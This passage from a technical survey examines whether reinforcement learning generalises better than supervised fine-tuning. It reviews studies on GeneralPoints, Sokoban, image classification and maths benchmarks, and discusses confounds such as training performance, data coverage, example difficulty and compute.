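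Pretrained models may have a further advantage early in fine-tuning. Ponnock cites Andreassen and colleagues (2022), who found that such models lose effective robustness as they are fine-tuned, so an early checkpoint may still have general skills that the finished model has lost.

The amount of training data is another hidden difference between models. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained four kinds of robot policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Policies with smaller errors on held-out demonstrations succeeded more often on the real robot. But the errors mostly tracked the number of training demonstrations, and the relationship vanished among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations. A line fitted to checkpoints trained on different amounts of data may likewise describe the effect of data, and may not apply to a method that raises the training score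 in some other way.

Choosing checkpoints by a noisy score creates a simpler error. If researchers test each checkpoint on 50 episodes and the true success rate is 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, so a checkpoint that seems to match the target may be well above or below it. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the chosen checkpoints again on fresh episodes.

Comparing the methods at several scores makes it easier to see whether one leads throughout or only at a particular stage. But the comparison is only possible up to the weaker method's best score. In the DRILL experiments, WMPO never got beyond about 65% on the standard tasks, so its checkpoints can't show how well a WMPO policy would generalise if it reached DRILL's 81%.

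## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning in language models

A language model is also a policy: it observes the text so far and picks the next piece of text. Developers can train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, often just for getting the final result right. If x is a question and y an answer, SFT minimises the first quantity below and RL maximises the second:

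$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

Here π is the model, $y_t$ is the t-th piece of the answer and r is the reward. SFT trains on answers from a dataset, while RL trains on answers the model generates itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SFT is closely related to behaviour cloning.

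Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) may do better on new tasks than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because they learned the training tasks better, or had more suitable data or more compute. Better results on new tasks therefore don't by themselves establish what many researchers believe, that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

### The original comparison

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on two tasks whose rules change between training and test. GeneralPoints gives the model four playing cards and asks for a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It turns by compass direction ("north") in training and by relative direction ("left") in the test. The prompt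 always states the current rule, so a model that follows instructions could adapt.

Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO. The table gives the percentage of hands solved in GeneralPoints and of correct steps in V-IRL, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
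| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* plots scores under the training rules as curves. On GeneralPoints with images, SFT never rose much above 30% and fell well short of RL, even in ten extra runs with other settings. Poor training may therefore explain part of the out-of-distribution difference between SFT and RL on that task. The paper treats this result as an anomaly, which suggests that SFT roughly kept up with RL on the other tasks.

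SFT also fell below its starting point in all four tests. On V-IRL it fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, whereas a method that only learned slowly would have stayed near 80.8%. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on one task at a time. RL gained 6.8 points on the trained task and 2.3 on others, while SFT gained 4.0 on the trained task and lost 5.1 on the others. RL's larger gain on the trained task might explain why it improved more on other tasks, but not why SFT made the models worse on them.

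Chu and colleagues gave both methods the same estimated amount of compute, including the compute used to generate RL's attempts. But SFT learned from single ideal answers, while RL practised with a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. The test also allowed retries. On the text version of GeneralPoints, RL improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts but only 0.5 with one. Unfamiliarity with retries does not fully explain SFT's decline, because SFT also got worse when its examples included mistakes and the checker's messages.

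Other tests changed what the models saw. After training on black cards, RL scored 41.2% on red cards and SFT 13.7%, from a starting point of 23.6%. This was the image version of GeneralPoints, where SFT had trained poorly, so the two methods were not matched on training performance. After training on routes in New York, RL scored 77.8% on routes in nine cities and SFT 11.1%, from a starting point of 16.7%. That test had only 18 routes, so SFT's decline was a single route, from 3 to 2, while RL's improvement was still large, from 3 to 14.

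### Instructions that never change in training

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that SFT fails these tests because the training instructions never vary. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, and the test prompt replaced them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. A Qwen model trained by SFT on bare answers solved 98% of puzzles with the original commands and none with renamed commands.

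To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake test in which the prompt renamed the commands but the game still accepted only the original words. A model could succeed only by ignoring the new names. The Qwen model solved 93% of these Sokoban puzzles, so it could still play the game but no longer followed the instructions. A Llama model showed the same pattern on both Sokoban and GeneralPoints, but Qwen did not show it on GeneralPoints, where it scored 1% on the fake test.

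Lin and colleagues then used four random words as the commands in each training example and explained them in the prompt. They also tried examples that included step-by-step reasoning. The table gives Qwen's success rates on Sokoban, averaged over three versions with renamed commands and three harder versions with larger grids or more boxes.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed commands | Harder puzzles |
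|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied commands | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied commands | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

SFT with bare answers and varied commands scores 0.91 on familiar puzzles and RL scores 0.90, so better training can't explain why SFT leads by about 21 points on renamed commands. But varying the commands also made the test much more like the training. The study includes no RL run with varied commands, and such a run might have improved just as much.

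On GeneralPoints, SFT on answers without reasoning scored 0.61 under the training rule, compared with 0.93 for RL, so its low test scores partly reflect poor training. Adding reasoning to the training examples raised SFT's score to 0.95. SFT then beat RL on all six altered versions of the task, by 3 to 11 points, even though the rules did not vary during training. The lack of reasoning in the original examples may therefore have caused much of SFT's poor performance.

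The data still favoured SFT in one respect, because the reasoning examples came from another model that had already trained on the same task with RL, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. They also chose each method's best checkpoint using an average that included the altered tests, which can inflate the results of methods whose test scores fluctuate. The Llama model they used as an RL baseline solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, so its 19% with renamed commands is weak evidence of how RL generalises.

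### Stopping supervised training too early

SFT may also look worse because the model has not finished training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long solutions to maths problems and tested them on other subjects, such as science and programming. Scores on those subjects often fell early in training, then recovered and rose above their starting level.

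In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained in two ways, each with 640 updates of the same size. One run went through about 20,000 examples once, and the other went through 2,500 examples eight times. Before this training, the model scored 44.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The single pass raised the score to 46.8%, and the eight passes raised it to 59.9%.

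Repetition also improved maths performance, from 92.9% to 94.9% on the MATH500 test and from 48.0% to 61.7% on harder competition problems. The higher science score is therefore not evidence of better generalisation at equal training performance. It does suggest that studies with short SFT runs may have compared a well-trained RL model with a poorly trained SFT model. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that some methods seemed to beat SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training software.

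### Removing the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, looked for the cause in the difficulty of the training examples. Their RL algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The advantage of answer k is

$$A^k = \frac{r^k - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \delta}$$

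where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. GRPO therefore learns mainly from questions that the model sometimes gets right. SFT learns from all of them, including those it always gets wrong.

Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each training question and called the question easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They compared GRPO with SFT on all the questions, on medium ones only, and on easy and medium ones together. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model. ImageNet and RefCOCO are the in-distribution tests. In RefCOCO, Ref-L4 and Lisa, the model must locate an object from a description.

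| Test | SFT, all | GRPO | SFT, medium | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.7 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 39.1 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| RefCOCO | 90.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Ref-L4 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Lisa | 69.6 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Average of the four out-of-distribution tests | 57.6 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 |

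(The paper gives the last average as 62.1, but the four scores average 61.1.)

Ordinary SFT beat GRPO by 2.9 points on ImageNet and matched it on RefCOCO, but scored 1.9 points lower on the out-of-distribution average. A higher in-distribution score therefore cannot explain GRPO's out-of-distribution lead. SFT on medium examples beat GRPO by 0.9 points on the same average, although GRPO still scored higher on ImageNet-A and Lisa.

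All four versions trained for 600 updates, but GRPO used more compute because it generated eight answers per question. Even including the time to sort the examples, filtered SFT was 4.9 times as fast as GRPO on ImageNet and 3.2 times as fast on RefCOCO. The better out-of-distribution scores therefore don't require extra compute.

An earlier experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of difficulty even better. Lu and colleagues used SFT on equally large sets of easy, medium and hard examples, with 100 updates each. The medium and hard sets produced almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.5% and 85.3%, but the ImageNet-R scores were 58.7% and 43.3%. Since the learning method, amount of data, number of updates and in-distribution score were all equal or nearly so, the choice of examples is the likely cause of the 15-point difference.

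This does not prove that ignoring hard examples is why RL generalises better. Filtering also removes answers the model would rarely or never give by itself, and learning from such answers may be harmful whether or not the questions are hard. Because only an exact match counts as correct, some hard images may be ones the model recognises but labels with a different word.

Filtering did not always close the gap. Most of these runs trained only a small set of added weights, but when Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R and SFT on medium examples scored 45.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both scored about 47%.

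### Matching the number of attempts

RL also trains on more answers than SFT when both use the same questions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL raised its average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

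SFT on one correct solution per problem reached nearly the same maths score, 50.3 with solutions from a stronger model and 51.3 with solutions from the RL-trained model. Both SFT models did worse than RL on the other tasks. At this point, the comparison is close to matched on maths and favours RL. But RL had practised on eight attempts per problem, so Hou and colleagues changed the SFT data in three steps:

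- They kept one solution for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. General reasoning improved even though the dataset was smaller, which fits the finding that impossible examples do harm.
- They included as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in total. SFT then came close to RL on the other tasks.
- They added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match the total number of attempts. SFT then did about as well as RL or better, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain useful steps.

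With the full number of attempts, SFT on solutions drawn 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger model generalised better than RL. This shows that SFT can generalise as well as RL, but the student may have benefited from what its main teacher had already learned through RL, as with the copied Procgen policies.

Some of the original difference may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on the stronger model's solutions 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so many of the SFT model's answers were probably in a form the scoring program could not parse.

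Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to its coverage of rare solution methods. In their theoretical model, each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own clue in the prompt. The SFT data contains one answer often and the others rarely. An out-of-distribution prompt contains only one clue, so only the matching answer is correct.

Both methods learn to answer the training questions with an error probability of at most log K / K. RL rewards every correct answer equally and learns to use all the clues, so its out-of-distribution error shrinks at least as fast as 1/K³. SFT does as well if each answer needed in the test makes up at least 1 / log K of the training examples for its question. If each makes up no more than 1 / K, SFT is right at most half the time.

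The theory describes two models that both have high in-distribution accuracy but generalise differently, and it attributes the difference to the data. But it assumes that the model already associates each clue with its answer, and that RL can optimise over all answers at once. In practice, RL can only reward solutions that the model samples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result, that RL strengthens every valid strategy while SFT strengthens only the demonstrated ones. However, one of the paper's SFT models outscored its RL models on GPQA-Diamond.

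SFT does not always match RL, even with equal data. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They measured skill as the improvement over a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, much like subtracting a random floor. With the same training data, RL transferred unevenly to other types of question, while SFT collapsed, and adding RL after SFT did not reverse the collapse.

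### Training on the test questions

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* tests whether common language-model benchmarks can detect poor generalisation. It compares T, the test score of a model trained on the training questions, with the upper reference U, the test score of a model trained on the test questions. The shortfall is (U − T) / U. The table gives test scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The SFT model trained on the training questions learned from worked solutions.

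| Benchmark | Untrained | RL: training questions | RL: test questions | SFT: training questions | SFT: test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler (maths) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

The shortfall is below 1% for RL on every benchmark and between 5% and 36% for SFT. However, SFT on the training questions made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, and even SFT on the test questions improved it only on DeepScaler, by about a point. The SFT shortfalls therefore reflect a training method that damaged the model, and they are poor evidence of how SFT models generalise when trained well.

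The difference probably vanishes for RL because a reward for the right result does not show the model a solution to memorise. RL mainly makes the model better at using skills it already has, and training on similar questions can do this equally well. After RL on the MATH test questions, the model still got 26% of them wrong, so it had not memorised them all. RL on a tenth of the training questions gave almost the same score, 73.6%.

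Subtracting the untrained model's score, B, helps show whether this is good generalisation or an undemanding test. The fraction (T − B) / (U − B) is 0.98 for HeadQA and 1.01 for MATH, so RL gained about as much from training on other questions of the same kind as from training on the test questions. This is real generalisation, but only to held-out questions from the same source.

The test also leaves little room for poor generalisation to show. If training does not make the model worse, U − T can be at most U − B, which is 3.5 points on GSM8K and only 2.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH. U − B is 23 points on HeadQA, but the larger untrained model scored below the smaller one there (52.2% against 55.0%), so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

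Harsher tests in the same paper showed limits. After RL on 2,000 similar problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.3 points higher than the untrained model on the new problems most like the training problems, but 2.5 points lower on those least like them. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems. The steady decline across five groups is stronger evidence of a limit than the loss itself. When the researchers replaced a standard mathematical rule with an invented one, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The paper gives no corresponding scores for the untrained model, so this drop does not show that RL made the model less flexible.

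### Explanations that each comparison rules out

No study made training performance, data and compute equal for SFT and RL all at once, but each rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | What was equal or nearly equal | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: SFT and RL | Starting model and estimated compute | SFT scored worse only because it learned too slowly | Fixed instructions and a lack of reasoning examples held SFT back |
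| Lin and colleagues: SFT with varied commands and RL | Score on familiar Sokoban puzzles | SFT is unable to handle renamed commands | RL would improve as much with the same variety |
| Lu and colleagues: SFT and GRPO | Questions and number of updates, with SFT level or ahead in distribution | RL leads because of a higher in-distribution score | RL benefits from ignoring hard examples or from using its own answers |
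| Lu and colleagues: SFT on medium and hard examples | Method, amount of data, updates and ImageNet score | Better training causes the difference on ImageNet-R | Difficulty itself, or answers unlike the model's own, does the harm |
| Hou and colleagues: SFT and RL | Maths score and number of attempts | SFT is inherently worse at generalising | SFT needs solutions from an RL-trained model to do so well |
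| *Rethinking RL Evaluation*: RL on training and test questions | Method and starting model | RL's gains depend on having seen the particular questions | The gains disappear on less similar questions |
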